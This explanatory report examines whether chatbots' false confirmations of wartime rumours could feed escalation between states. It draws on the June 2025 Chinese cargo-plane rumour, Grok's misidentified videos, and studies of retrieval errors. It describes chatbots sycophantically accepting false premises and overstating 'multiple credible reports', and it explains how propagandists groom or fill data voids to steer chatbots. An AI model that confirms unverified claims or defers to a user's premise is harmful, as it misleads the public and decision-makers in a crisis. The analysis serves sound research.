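# Could false confirmations from public chatbots feed escalation in interstate crises?

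## Crises, rumours and the chatbots people ask about them

Chatbots are public AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, that answer questions in ordinary language and can usually search the web. People now use them to check rumours about wars. Some allege foreign military involvement, meaning troops, weapons, aircraft or direct help from a state that is not openly a party to the conflict. A chatbot gives a false confirmation when it presents an untrue claim as true or accepts it as the premise of its reply. The concern is that false confirmations could help push a dispute between states towards war or draw new states into an existing one.

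Suppose two neighbouring states have exchanged fire for several days, and a post claims that a third country has flown missiles to one of them. A reader asks a chatbot whether this is true, and the chatbot wrongly says yes, adding a link or two. Something close to this happened in June 2025 with a rumour about Chinese cargo planes flying to Iran. A single wrong answer reaches only one user, so such errors could matter to governments only if enough people act on them or if one reaches somebody with influence over a decision. The opposite error is a false denial, in which the chatbot says that a real event did not happen. This has its own dangers during a crisis, when a missile shipment might really be under way.

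### Crisis and misperception

An interstate crisis is a confrontation in which governments see a raised risk of war and little time to decide. Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, say more exactly that a state is in a foreign policy crisis when its highest-level decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time in which to respond, and a high probability of military hostilities. Their data set lists 445 international crises from the end of the First World War to the end of 2004, or about five a year.

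All three conditions depend on perception, so a government that wrongly believes a hostile power has joined its enemy can meet every one of them. The two researchers also count crises that begin during a war, when an adverse change in the military balance can replace the condition of a rising chance of hostilities. A foreign arms shipment would be such a change, and a rumour of one is a claim that the balance has already shifted.

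The standard work on how leaders misjudge other states is Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976, new edition 2017). According to a summary on The Cove, an Australian Army website, the book starts from the point that anyone who wants to act intelligently must predict how others will behave. Here, a misperception means a mistaken belief about another state's actions, abilities or intentions. Jervis's *War and Misperception* (1988) defines the term more broadly to include inaccurate inferences, miscalculations of consequences, and misjudgments about how others will react to one's policies.

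These errors are distinct in the missile example. The belief that the third country has sent arms is an inaccurate inference. The belief that bombing the airfield would end the supply miscalculates the consequences, and the belief that the third country would accept the bombing quietly misjudges its reaction. A chatbot that confirms the rumour supplies only the first error, and a government would have to make the other two itself. Jervis observed in an earlier research note, *Hypotheses on Misperception*, that an actor may misperceive both what another state has done and what it intends to do. A report of an arms delivery concerns an action, but a worried government will probably respond to the intention it reads into the delivery.

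Jervis thought it impossible to reach definitive conclusions about how misperception affects war, because wars have many causes and misperceptions have many effects. He also noted that war can occur even when both sides see each other accurately. Evidence that a government held a false belief just before a war therefore does not show that the belief caused the war.

### Three kinds of escalation

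Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, including the entry of new states. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a monograph by Forrest Morgan and four colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, adds the condition that the rise must cross a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. Thresholds are subjective, so the two sides may not agree on where they lie. Using a new kind of weapon may cross a threshold, as may widening the war to new territory or participants, which strategists call horizontal escalation. Most governments would recognise the entry of a third country as a threshold, so a rumour of it carries more weight than an exaggerated casualty count.

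RAND distinguishes three mechanisms:

- **Deliberate escalation.** A state crosses a threshold more or less knowingly because it expects to gain or to avoid a loss. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to strangle the British war economy, and the policy helped bring the United States in against it.
- **Inadvertent escalation.** A state acts on purpose but does not foresee that the other side will treat the act as an escalation. In 1950 United Nations forces advanced into North Korea after Washington had dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China intervened, and the war went on for two more years.
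- **Accidental escalation.** Something happens that nobody in charge intended. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities.

A false report does not fit neatly under any of these headings. A government that bombs an airfield because it mistakenly believes foreign missiles have arrived there has escalated deliberately, but because of an error. RAND considers this case and concludes that it "resembles accidental escalation in some ways". The same rumour could also cause escalation through the other mechanisms. The government might move air defences to the border as a precaution, and its neighbour might read the move as preparation for an attack. Or an air-defence crew, on edge because it expects the third country's aircraft, might shoot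 down an airliner.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. RAND recommends deterrence against deliberate escalation, clear thresholds against inadvertent escalation, and good control over one's own forces against accidents. None of these corrects a false belief about who is fighting. Deterrence might even strengthen that belief, since a warning from the third country to leave the airfield alone could look like proof that it has something there to protect. According to HCSS, a security think tank in The Hague, escalation easily reinforces itself once a crisis has started, because not losing becomes a goal in itself. A correction that arrives after the first retaliation may therefore come too late to reverse the escalation.

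### How a chatbot with web search produces an answer

The language model inside a chatbot learned from text that its developer collected up to a certain date. It holds nothing about an event from this morning, so for fresh news the chatbot has to look things up. In outline, the process runs as follows:

1. The user types a question, and the system turns it into one or more search queries. The user's wording tends to carry over, so a question about missiles from a named country brings up pages about missiles from that country.
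2. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the system copies passages from some of them into the text that the model works from. This step is retrieval.
3. The model writes a reply a fragment at a time, drawing on the question, the passages and what it learned in training. It usually attaches links to some of the pages.

The chatbot's answer about this morning can be only as accurate as the pages it found and its reading of them, because it does not check with a ministry or send anyone to look at the runway.

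Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how much chatbots' answers depend on the web pages they retrieve. Over fourteen days in February 2026, they put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots, drawn from that day's BBC News reporting in six languages. When they switched web search off in a separate test, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. With search on, more than 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot used the wrong source or failed to find the relevant material. When it found the right page, it almost always extracted the right answer. Different chatbots drew on substantially different sets of sources when asked about the same events.

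Newer models have since replaced the ones in that test, but the dependence on retrieval comes from the design, and it makes rumours harder to check. Every question in the experiment could be answered from a BBC article. If a rumoured arms shipment never took place, there may be no article to find. Newspapers rarely report that a shipment did not happen until the rumour has spread widely enough to warrant a denial. Until then, most of the pages that mention the shipment may be repeating the rumour.

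The language of the question can also change the answer. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT, Claude and Gemini models to rate twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (most pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (most pro-Russian), the answers averaged about −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian. People on opposite sides of a crisis can therefore ask the same chatbot the same question in their own languages and get different impressions. But the statements were mostly matters of judgment, such as who bears responsibility for the war, so the result does not show that a chatbot would confirm an arms shipment in one language and deny it in another. Chupilkin adds that users may take an AI answer for an independent assessment without knowing which sources went into it.

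### Private answers and public ones

Most chatbot conversations are private, so a wrong answer spreads only if the user repeats it or posts a screenshot. Since March 2025, however, users of the social network X have been able to tag Grok, its built-in chatbot, in a reply to any post. Grok answers in the same thread, where everyone reading the post can see it.

MPR News' *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025), a story by the US broadcaster NPR, describes how users asked the chatbot Grok about the war in June 2025. An AI-generated video that appeared to show a bombed-out airport drew almost 7 million views, and hundreds of users tagged Grok to ask whether it was real. Grok called it probably real in some replies and probably inauthentic in others, sometimes minutes apart. Researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab collected more than 100,000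 posts from the first three days of the war in which users tagged Grok about the conflict.

A public answer reaches more people than a private one, and it appears directly under the rumour, where it can make the post more or less credible. Other users can also dispute it, and some posts carry Community Notes, which are corrections that X users write and rate. Researchers can count public answers, but nobody outside the companies can count private ones. When NPR wrote its story, neither the social media companies nor the chatbot makers had shared data on how often people ask about current events. The best-documented false confirmations are therefore likely to be public, and they may differ from what people read in private.

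### How many people ask

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September. Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave the same figure for ChatGPT users that day, according to Rocha (2026) in *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*, an article in the Portuguese newspaper Observador. The figure covers all uses, from homework to computer code.

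Far fewer people use chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the annual Digital News Report, found that 10% of respondents used a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called chatbots their main source of news. The report draws on an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Tobitt (2026), in *Publishing trends for 2026*, noted that the growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe, while use in the UK and the US did not change.

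The 1.2 billion figure counts one company's users, while the 10% is the share of survey respondents using any chatbot, so multiplying them does not show that 120 million people check the news with ChatGPT. Neither figure measures how many people ask chatbots about a rumour during a crisis, which would be the most useful number.

In the survey, 17% of the youngest age group and 5% of the oldest use chatbots for news weekly. The share is 18% among the heaviest consumers of news, 16% on the far left and 15% on the far right. Heavy news consumers and people at the political extremes are small groups, but they care about public affairs and may be more likely than most to speak up in a crisis. Among people who use chatbots for news, 35% said they get the latest news and 33% said they have the chatbot assess the reliability of a news source, a use that ranks especially high in Hong Kong, Turkey,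 Hungary and Romania. Checking a rumour has something in common with both uses.

About 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Across the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked about links, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often click through to the original source, so probably fewer than half of the users regularly do so. These figures are self-reported, and respondents may overstate how often they check sources.

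### The route from rumour to decision

For a false confirmation to contribute to escalation through public opinion, several things have to happen in order.

| Link | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rumour to confirmation | Someone asks, and the chatbot presents the claim as true | The chatbot finds a denial, or replies that it has no reliable report |
| Confirmation to belief | The answer makes people surer than the rumour alone had made them | They distrust the chatbot, or were already convinced |
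| Belief to public pressure | Enough people demand action for leaders to notice | They keep the belief to themselves, or believe it and still want restraint |
| Pressure to decision | Leaders take a step they would not otherwise have taken | Their own intelligence contradicts the rumour, or they hold back anyway |

Part of the pressure may come from audience costs, the domestic political damage a leader suffers for making a threat and then backing down. A second path doesn't involve the public. An official, an adviser or a junior member of staff asks a chatbot, or reads a news story that relied on one, and the claim goes into a briefing. This path is shorter and needs only one misled person in the right office, but that person can usually check the claim with colleagues and against classified reporting.

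Evidence for one link in the table does not establish the full sequence. An audit that finds a chatbot confirming a rumour does not show that anybody believed it, and an experiment in which chatbot answers change beliefs does not show that a cabinet would notice the change. If each of the four links held half the time, the full sequence would occur once in sixteen attempts, or once in ten thousand if each held one time in ten. These figures are only illustrations, and they don't account for errors occurring in clusters. One misleading page near the top of the search results can give thousands of people the same wrong answer in an afternoon, so the chance that a single answer does harm is a poor guide to the risk in a whole crisis.

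Scholars of war have been most sceptical about the link between pressure and decision. In *Wars are not accidents*, Lin-Greenberg (2024) argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that leaders often hold back when the stakes are high. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States did not retaliate after Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane. In April 2024, Iran launched a large drone and missile attack on Israel, and no full-scale war between them followed. If real attacks do not always lead to war, a rumour about a cargo flight seems unlikely to start one.

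The objection has force, but it applies to fewer cases than it first seems to. Lin-Greenberg writes about wars that break out without policymakers' authorisation, which excludes a war that a government chooses to start over an arms shipment that never took place. Escalation also includes steps short of war, such as a mobilisation, a strike on a single airfield, or a third country's decision to send real weapons because it believes a rival has already done so.

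## How a chatbot comes to confirm a false rumour

In June 2025 several chatbots confirmed a false claim, based on a misread map, that Chinese military cargo planes had flown to Iran. Over the next six days the claim spread through anonymous accounts, two chatbots on X and a British newspaper, and then appeared in the answers of six chatbots in a test. At almost every stage someone could have stopped it by looking up a flight number.

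### The cargo-plane rumour of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and commercial aircraft stopped using Iranian airspace. The planes in the rumour were Boeing 747 freighters belonging to Cargolux, a Luxembourg airline in which a Chinese state carrier holds a minority stake. Cargolux flights from China to Luxembourg regularly stop in Turkmenistan's capital, Ashgabat, which is a few dozen kilometres from the Iranian border.

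The website Flightradar24 maps aircraft from the signals they broadcast. Its coverage is patchy in remote regions, partly because locating a plane with an older transponder takes at least four receivers (Euronews, 2026). When a plane leaves coverage, the site keeps showing an estimated position for up to 240 minutes, according to *Chinese arms flights to Iran claims false, based on misread flight data*, a summary of a fact-check by the French broadcaster France 24. The Cargolux freighters left coverage as they descended towards Ashgabat, and the site showed their estimated positions over Iran.

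On 14 June anonymous accounts on X posted screenshots of these icons and claimed that a Chinese cargo plane had switched off its transponder and flown secretly to Iran. Lin traced the claim in *False Claim that China is Supporting Iran in the War* for NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods and rates news sites. Jackson Hinkle, a pro-Iran commentator based in Florida, posted that China had sent a jet full of military aid, and the post drew 688,300 views. NewsGuard looked up the flight numbers shown in the screenshots in Flightradar24's flight history and found that none of the flights had landed in Iran or flown over it.

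Cargolux denied the story on Sunday 15 June, according to the Luxembourg news site Chronicle.lu. The same day, Flightradar24 reminded its users that positions outside its coverage are estimates and may be wrong. When one user asked why an aircraft would cut across Iran, the company replied, "They wouldn't", according to the trade publication Air Cargo News.

By then Grok had probably confirmed the rumour. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025), NewsGuard's monthly audit of chatbots, links to two wrong replies on X. Every post on X has an ID number that encodes when it was posted, which dates Grok's reply to 06:25 UTC on 15 June. Grok described the landing as a sign of "a secretive operation, likely involving military equipment or sanctioned goods". The other reply, posted by the account of Perplexity, an AI search company, at 16:27 UTC on 16 June, began, "Multiple credible reports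 confirm that a Chinese cargo plane recently landed in Iran".

The Telegraph, the British newspaper that did most to spread the claim, published its article on 17 June, after both chatbots had replied. Grok and Perplexity must have relied on something else, probably posts on X and small websites. NewsGuard, by contrast, says that reputable newspapers filled the search results and misled the chatbots. Grok may have answered before Cargolux issued its denial, but Perplexity answered a day later.

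The Telegraph had two days to find the denial. It later added the airline's statement and more flight data to its article, but had apparently issued no correction by 23 June. The Australian site News.com.au and the Epoch Times repeated the story. Fox News reported that at least five flights had travelled from China to Iran, but further down quoted Tuvia Gering of the Atlantic Council, who correctly wrote that the planes stopped in Turkmenistan and that anyone who checked their tail numbers could see them take off again a few hours later. In Hong Kong, The Standard's *Mysterious disappearance of Chinese cargo flights near Iran raises questions* then attributed the tracking data to The Telegraph and Fox News as if they were independent sources, although Fox had taken much of its account from The Telegraph.

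France 24 published its fact-check on 19 June. That day, The Washington Stand's *China Sends 3 Mysterious Cargo Planes toward Iran* (2025) reported both France 24's findings and the airline's denial, but its headline suggested the opposite. On 20 June, *Red cargo mystery* (2025), published in India by Business Today, still said that nobody knew what the planes had carried. The China-Global South Project handled the claim better in *Chinese Cargo Planes Secretly Ferrying Supplies to Iran, Claim Online Sleuths*, where an editor noted that it might or might not be true and that "we just don't know at this time".

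Also on 20 June, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether Flightradar24's data showed that China had sent cargo planes with military aid to Iran. DeepSeek, Meta AI, Gemini, Mistral, Pi and You.com repeated the claim as fact. DeepSeek's answer relied on the planes never appearing in European airspace, a detail Fox News credits to The Telegraph, so the newspaper's version had probably reached at least one chatbot by then. Asking each chatbot one question once is not enough to give a failure rate, but the other five did not repeat the claim, so the error was avoidable.

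The rumour returned in January 2026, this time about a fleet of 16 Chinese military planes. NewsX (2026), an Indian news outlet, found no flight data or satellite images to support it. A later article in Defence Security Asia about an alleged Chinese airlift cited as evidence a line from June 2025 about aviation experts noting that such planes often carry weapons. Uncorrected articles stay online, where journalists and chatbots can find them.

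### Retrieval failures

In a February 2026 experiment, Suzgun and colleagues, a team led from Stanford, traced most of the chatbots' errors on BBC news questions to retrieval. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, answered 69.0% correctly.

Each question came with five options, which helps a chatbot that has incomplete information. In a later one-day test, the researchers removed the options, and average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. People who ask chatbots about a rumour don't supply five possible answers, so the lower figure is probably closer to their accuracy in ordinary use.

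The researchers had three language models sort the 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had found nothing sufficiently relevant. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the right topic that gave different details. Misreading the correct page accounted for 3.3%. One question came from a BBC Hindi article that gave Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%. The chatbots found English-language shipping pages that gave the share as 10–12%, and answered with that figure. Suzgun and colleagues call such answers "smart wrong", because they faithfully repeat what a page says when that page doesn't settle the question.

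DeepSeek's answer about the cargo planes looks like an error of this type. A search might easily have missed the pages that would have corrected it. The Cargolux statement, as Air Cargo News quotes it, concerns Iranian airspace and mentions neither China nor weapons. A query about Chinese military aid to Iran shares far more words with The Telegraph's article and its copies than with the denial. People checking a rumour search for the words used in it, but companies tend to deny the part that affects their business, in their own terms.

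### False premises and sycophancy

People who half believe a rumour may ask, for example, why China is arming Iran or how many planes have landed, rather than whether the rumour is true. Such questions contain a false premise that the chatbot has to notice before it can answer properly.

Suzgun and colleagues tested this by asking each of four chatbots 100 questions drawn from four days of US and Canadian news. Each question changed one detail of a real event. For example, the BBC described the nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The question asked instead who the six survivors were, and one of the options gave the description of the dead. A chatbot that detected the error could choose a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer".

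| Chatbot | Accuracy on all ordinary questions | Accuracy with a false premise | False premises it noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5 did barely better than a chatbot choosing at random, which would have scored about 17%. Each chatbot got 100 questions, so luck could explain the gap between Gemini and Claude, but not the one between Grok and GPT-5.

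The results in the last two columns don't always go together. Grok often reached the right answer without mentioning the false detail, because its search had found the true facts. Claude often noticed the false detail but still picked a wrong option. For somebody checking a rumour, noticing may matter more than the final choice, since a reply that questions the premise at least warns the reader. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time and gave no warning.

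The researchers connect these failures with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe. In conversation, this usually means deferring to the user's opinion. Suzgun and colleagues describe a version that affects retrieval, in which the chatbot assumes the user's account of events is true, searches for material that fits it and presents the result as an answer. A question about why China sent planes leads the chatbot to search for Chinese motives, which are easy to find. Grok's reply of 15 June supported its claim of a landing that never happened by citing the two countries' strategic partnership and history of military cooperation, both of which are real.

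The experiment doesn't isolate sycophancy, however, because a chatbot may accept a false detail either in deference to the user or because it never checked. To separate the two, researchers would have to ask the same question on behalf of users who believe the claim and users who doubt it. The altered details were also small enough that many human readers would miss them. The existence of a Chinese airlift is a much larger premise and should be easier to question.

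A more recent test supports that guess. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories from China, Iran and Russia, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put the questions to six chatbots in July 2026. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots rejected the premise. But the shelling was in June, so fact-checkers had had weeks to publish, whereas people checking a rumour during a crisis ask within hours.

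### Thin early coverage

In the first hours of a rumour, the people spreading it may be the only ones who have written about it. Researchers use the term "data void" for a topic on which credible sources have published little and poor sources fill the search results. Grok answered about 26 hours after an early post that Talbot and Olson link to. The Telegraph had not yet written about the planes, and France 24's check came four days after Grok's answer.

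Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, according to NPR. Talbot and Olson give the same explanation for chatbots' poor results in June 2025, a month that included the Israel–Iran war, the shooting of two Minnesota state lawmakers and a fight over the US budget. They add that a chatbot cannot phone an airline. Several reporters who had the same screenshots and no published sources eventually phoned Cargolux.

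A data void ends when new pages are published, but these may be no more accurate than the posts they replace. Between 17 and 20 June, the cargo-plane story went from little coverage to wide coverage, mostly through articles derived from one newspaper report. Five such articles contain hardly more evidence than one. A reader who opens them all may notice that each cites The Telegraph. In retrieval, the model receives passages from different sites, and unless it traces where each one came from, they will look like independent agreement. Perplexity's phrase about multiple credible reports shows how this can sound to the user.

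Thin coverage also makes false denials more likely. On the first morning, a real shipment of missiles might look much like the Cargolux flights did, with a few anonymous posts, a strange flight path and silence from both governments. A chatbot that rejected every claim without mainstream confirmation would have been right about the Cargolux flights, but it would also deny a real shipment until mainstream outlets confirmed it.

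### Propaganda written for chatbots to find

Some propaganda sites may be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers. The best known belong to the Pravda network of about 150 sites. NewsGuard found that these sites only republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, which had investigated the network a month earlier, concluded that it appeared to be targeting chatbots. This tactic is usually called LLM grooming, after the large language models inside chatbots. A propagandist floods the web with false articles and hopes that developers will train models on them or that chatbots will retrieve them.

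How well this works is in dispute. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, criticises that figure because NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, had relied on obscure ones, and had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with those that repeated it.

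In the study's own test, on 22 April 2025, researchers in Manchester and Bern put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Of the 34 answers that cited one, four used it to support the false claim and about ten presented it as one side of conflicting reports. The sample of 13 questions is small, and the researchers call the work preliminary.

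Other evidence suggests that chatbots rarely cite these sites. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat, which cited some 28,700 sources in total. On Russia and Ukraine, it counted around 130 disinformation sources, about three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. In the July 2026 test, NPR found that chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines listed them. Claude cited such sites more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones. The sites may have caused the failures, or they may only dominate the search results for stories that nobody else has covered.

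The Misinformation Review study attributes the errors it found to data voids, since almost all the Pravda citations came in reply to questions about narrow claims that mainstream outlets had ignored. It treats this as evidence against grooming. But a propagandist can exploit a void, or create one by inventing a story so obscure that nobody else has written about it. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, notes earlier findings that hostile states may be targeting data voids. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, argues that AI systems that summarise the web reinforce a story once it has saturated fringe outlets. The low rates are therefore reassuring about well-covered subjects, but less so about a claim as new and narrow as a report of a secret airlift on its first day.

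Propagandists can also impersonate a reputable outlet, which would mislead a chatbot that simply prefers such outlets. NPR's test included a story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed it to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. A video impersonating the magazine had made the claim, and pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had amplified it. Meta AI disclosed only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation.

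Meanwhile, some of the better sources are blocking automated access. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, examined state-funded media in a large collection of web pages that developers use to train models. Among the English-language pages from these media, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Most of the recent rise came from independent broadcasters blocking the programs that collect pages. State-funded media of all kinds still made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, and the study covered training text, not the live web that a chatbot searches. But similar restrictions affect live searches. The BBC restricts automated access to its site, and in the experiment by Suzgun and colleagues, which used only BBC stories, Claude never cited the BBC and GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of its answers.

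Published accounts of the cargo-plane rumour contain no evidence of a state campaign. The story suited both a pro-Iran commentator and the Epoch Times, which opposes the Chinese Communist Party, and both spread it.

### Misread images

The rumour rested on a viral video that human users were the first to misread. The video showed a flight by the Turkish carrier MNG Airlines, and France 24 found that the flight had never passed over Iran. Chatbots make similar mistakes with photographs and footage.

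*Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), analyses the wartime posts about Grok. Around a third of them dealt with requests to verify something, according to Jones's Euronews article *Elon Musk's AI chatbot struggled to fact-check Israel-Iran war, report says*. Grok gave conflicting answers about whether the AI-generated video of a ruined airport was real and which country it showed. In one reply, it placed the damage at Ben Gurion airport in Tel Aviv and attributed it to a Houthi missile from May. In another, it placed the damage at Mehrabad airport in Tehran and attributed it to Israeli air strikes.

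Euronews' own fact-checkers found that Grok had also accepted three other AI-generated videos as real, and linked them to attacks on an Iranian nuclear plant, the port of Haifa and the Weizmann Institute in Israel. It described a video of festival-goers in France as Israelis fleeing to Egypt, and one of an explosion in Malaysia as an Iranian missile hitting Tel Aviv. These last two videos were real footage of other events, so software that detects AI-generated images would not have helped, and somebody had to find out where each video first appeared.

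When users asked Grok to check a post, it drew on Community Notes, which made its answers more consistent but didn't stop it from contradicting itself, according to NPR (2025). The notes help only once volunteers have identified the image. Until then, the chatbot has little to go on beyond the picture and the text around it, and in a crisis that text often repeats the rumour.

An image can also make a false confirmation more dangerous by giving the claim a place and a time, which a government would need before it could retaliate. For example, a picture of a plane on a named runway suggests a target in a way that the vague claim "foreign planes are helping Iran" does not.

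### Different answers in different languages

People on opposite sides of a crisis usually ask their questions in different languages, and this can change the answer in two ways. The model's training text may favour one side in one language and the other side in another, and the chatbot's search may return different pages.

Chupilkin measured mainly the first effect. The answers about the war in Ukraine leaned towards Ukraine in all 112 languages, though less strongly in Russian than in Ukrainian. Chupilkin doesn't trace the differences to particular training texts, but finds that the answers in a language tend to match public opinion where people speak it. Across 35 countries, more Russia-leaning answers went with more favourable views of Russia (a correlation of 0.57).

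State control of the media is one likely cause. According to NPR, a recent study in Nature found that chatbots responded more positively to questions about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The study found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports 21,708 trials of models that accept both pictures and text. Answers adopted the Chinese state's framing in 16% of cases when the prompt was in Chinese and 6% when it was in English. Language had about the same effect on models from China and from elsewhere, so switching to a foreign chatbot would not remove it.

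The effect may be larger in languages with few web pages. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 7.8% of the Belarusian pages in their collection and 17.8% of the Uyghur ones. They also tested the second route, retrieval, by giving models state-media articles to read before asking about territorial disputes. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country that published the articles, most of all when the articles came from its English-language outlets, which write for foreigners. A government that wants a chatbot to support its territorial claims may therefore get more from its English news service than from its domestic one.

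Retrieval can also make answers in different languages more alike but less accurate. Every chatbot that Suzgun and colleagues tested did worst in Hindi, where accuracy averaged 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other five languages. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but their searches often missed the relevant Hindi article and returned English pages, and they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Part of the gap arose because BBC Hindi carries more local stories, which are harder to find in any language. The researchers also sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English results.

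Many of the Hindi failures concerned village-level incidents and statements by people whom the English-language press had barely covered. Border clashes often begin with such incidents. If soldiers exchanged fire near an Indian village, the first accurate account might appear in a Hindi newspaper, but a chatbot asked about it in Hindi might still answer from an English summary of something else.

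Most of this evidence concerns opinions, framing and ordinary news. The closest work on disputed facts of war is an earlier study, cited by Chupilkin, that compared ChatGPT's estimates of conflict deaths when it was asked in Arabic and in Hebrew, and in Turkish and in Kurdish. An equivalent experiment for a rumour about foreign troops would ask the same chatbot the same question on the same day in the languages of both sides. NPR and NewsGuard asked all their questions in English.

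## How often chatbots err about wars under way

Published error rates for chatbots on wartime claims range from 10% to 90%. Both figures come from the same chatbot in the same month, with only the wording of the request changed. Tests also differ in which claims they use, whether they use text or pictures, and how they access the chatbot, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of.

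### Grok in the wars of 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, about two months after X began letting users tag Grok in any thread. AFP's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) reported that Grok mistook old footage of Khartoum airport in Sudan for a missile strike on Pakistan's Nur Khan air base. Grok also said footage of a burning building in Nepal "likely" showed Pakistan's military response to Indian strikes. *Why Grok's AI Fact-Checks On Operation Sindoor Cannot Be Trusted* (Chowdhury, 2025), written for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, found more errors. Grok mistook a video game clip for real air combat, and wildfires in Chile for an Indian attack on the Pakistani city of Sialkot. It also said that a deepfake of the Pakistani military's chief spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets appeared to come from an official press conference, and that there was no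 evidence of AI.

The deepfake is the most worrying of these because an admission by a senior officer would carry far more weight than an anonymous clip of a fire. But Chowdhury adds that many of Grok's checks during the conflict were accurate. Fact-checkers collect errors to correct them, and neither article gives the ratio of correct answers to wrong ones.

Evidence from the Israel–Iran war a month later comes closer to an error rate. DFRLab collected about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish between 12 and 15 June 2025, and used a language model to identify the nearly 130,000 about the conflict. Nearly half of these dealt with misinformation and verification, a larger share than the third that Jones reported for Euronews. However, DFRLab's error rate covers only Grok's replies about one post, the AI-generated video of a ruined airport.

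Users tagged Grok about that video 353 times, and Grok replied 312 times. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of the replies confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. The share is 34% with replies that accepted the damage but placed it at another airport. The earliest screenshot of the note dates from 2:39 pm Eastern time, and Grok began citing the note at 2:40. It cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was inauthentic, although some replies still called the footage real.

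Grok did much better on a written rumour from the same week. A post seen more than four million times claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. Its author had posted the same claim earlier as an April Fool's joke. In the more than 170 replies that DFRLab examined, Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim. Grok's performance differed so much between the two cases that an average would be misleading.

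Grok also gave contradictory replies about whether an X account named Daily Iran Military was the official account of Iran's military. In a crisis, mistaking an unofficial account for a military's own could be more serious than attributing a video to the wrong place, because its posts could be read as the military announcing or threatening an attack.

### The war that began in February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the war spread across the region before a ceasefire on 8 April. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service run by the organisation ASL19, reviewed Grok's answers during the first month. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026) describes an AI-generated video of missiles falling on Israel. When a user asked about it in English, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes and gave a date. In Arabic, it said the video had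 nothing to do with Iran and linked it to Gaza. Both answers were wrong. Grok also misidentified footage of an earlier Israeli strike on Gaza as recent footage from Tehran.

Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a US journalism school, told Factnameh that Grok guesses what an image shows, partly from the words of the question, rather than examining it as an investigator would. A change of language can therefore change the guess.

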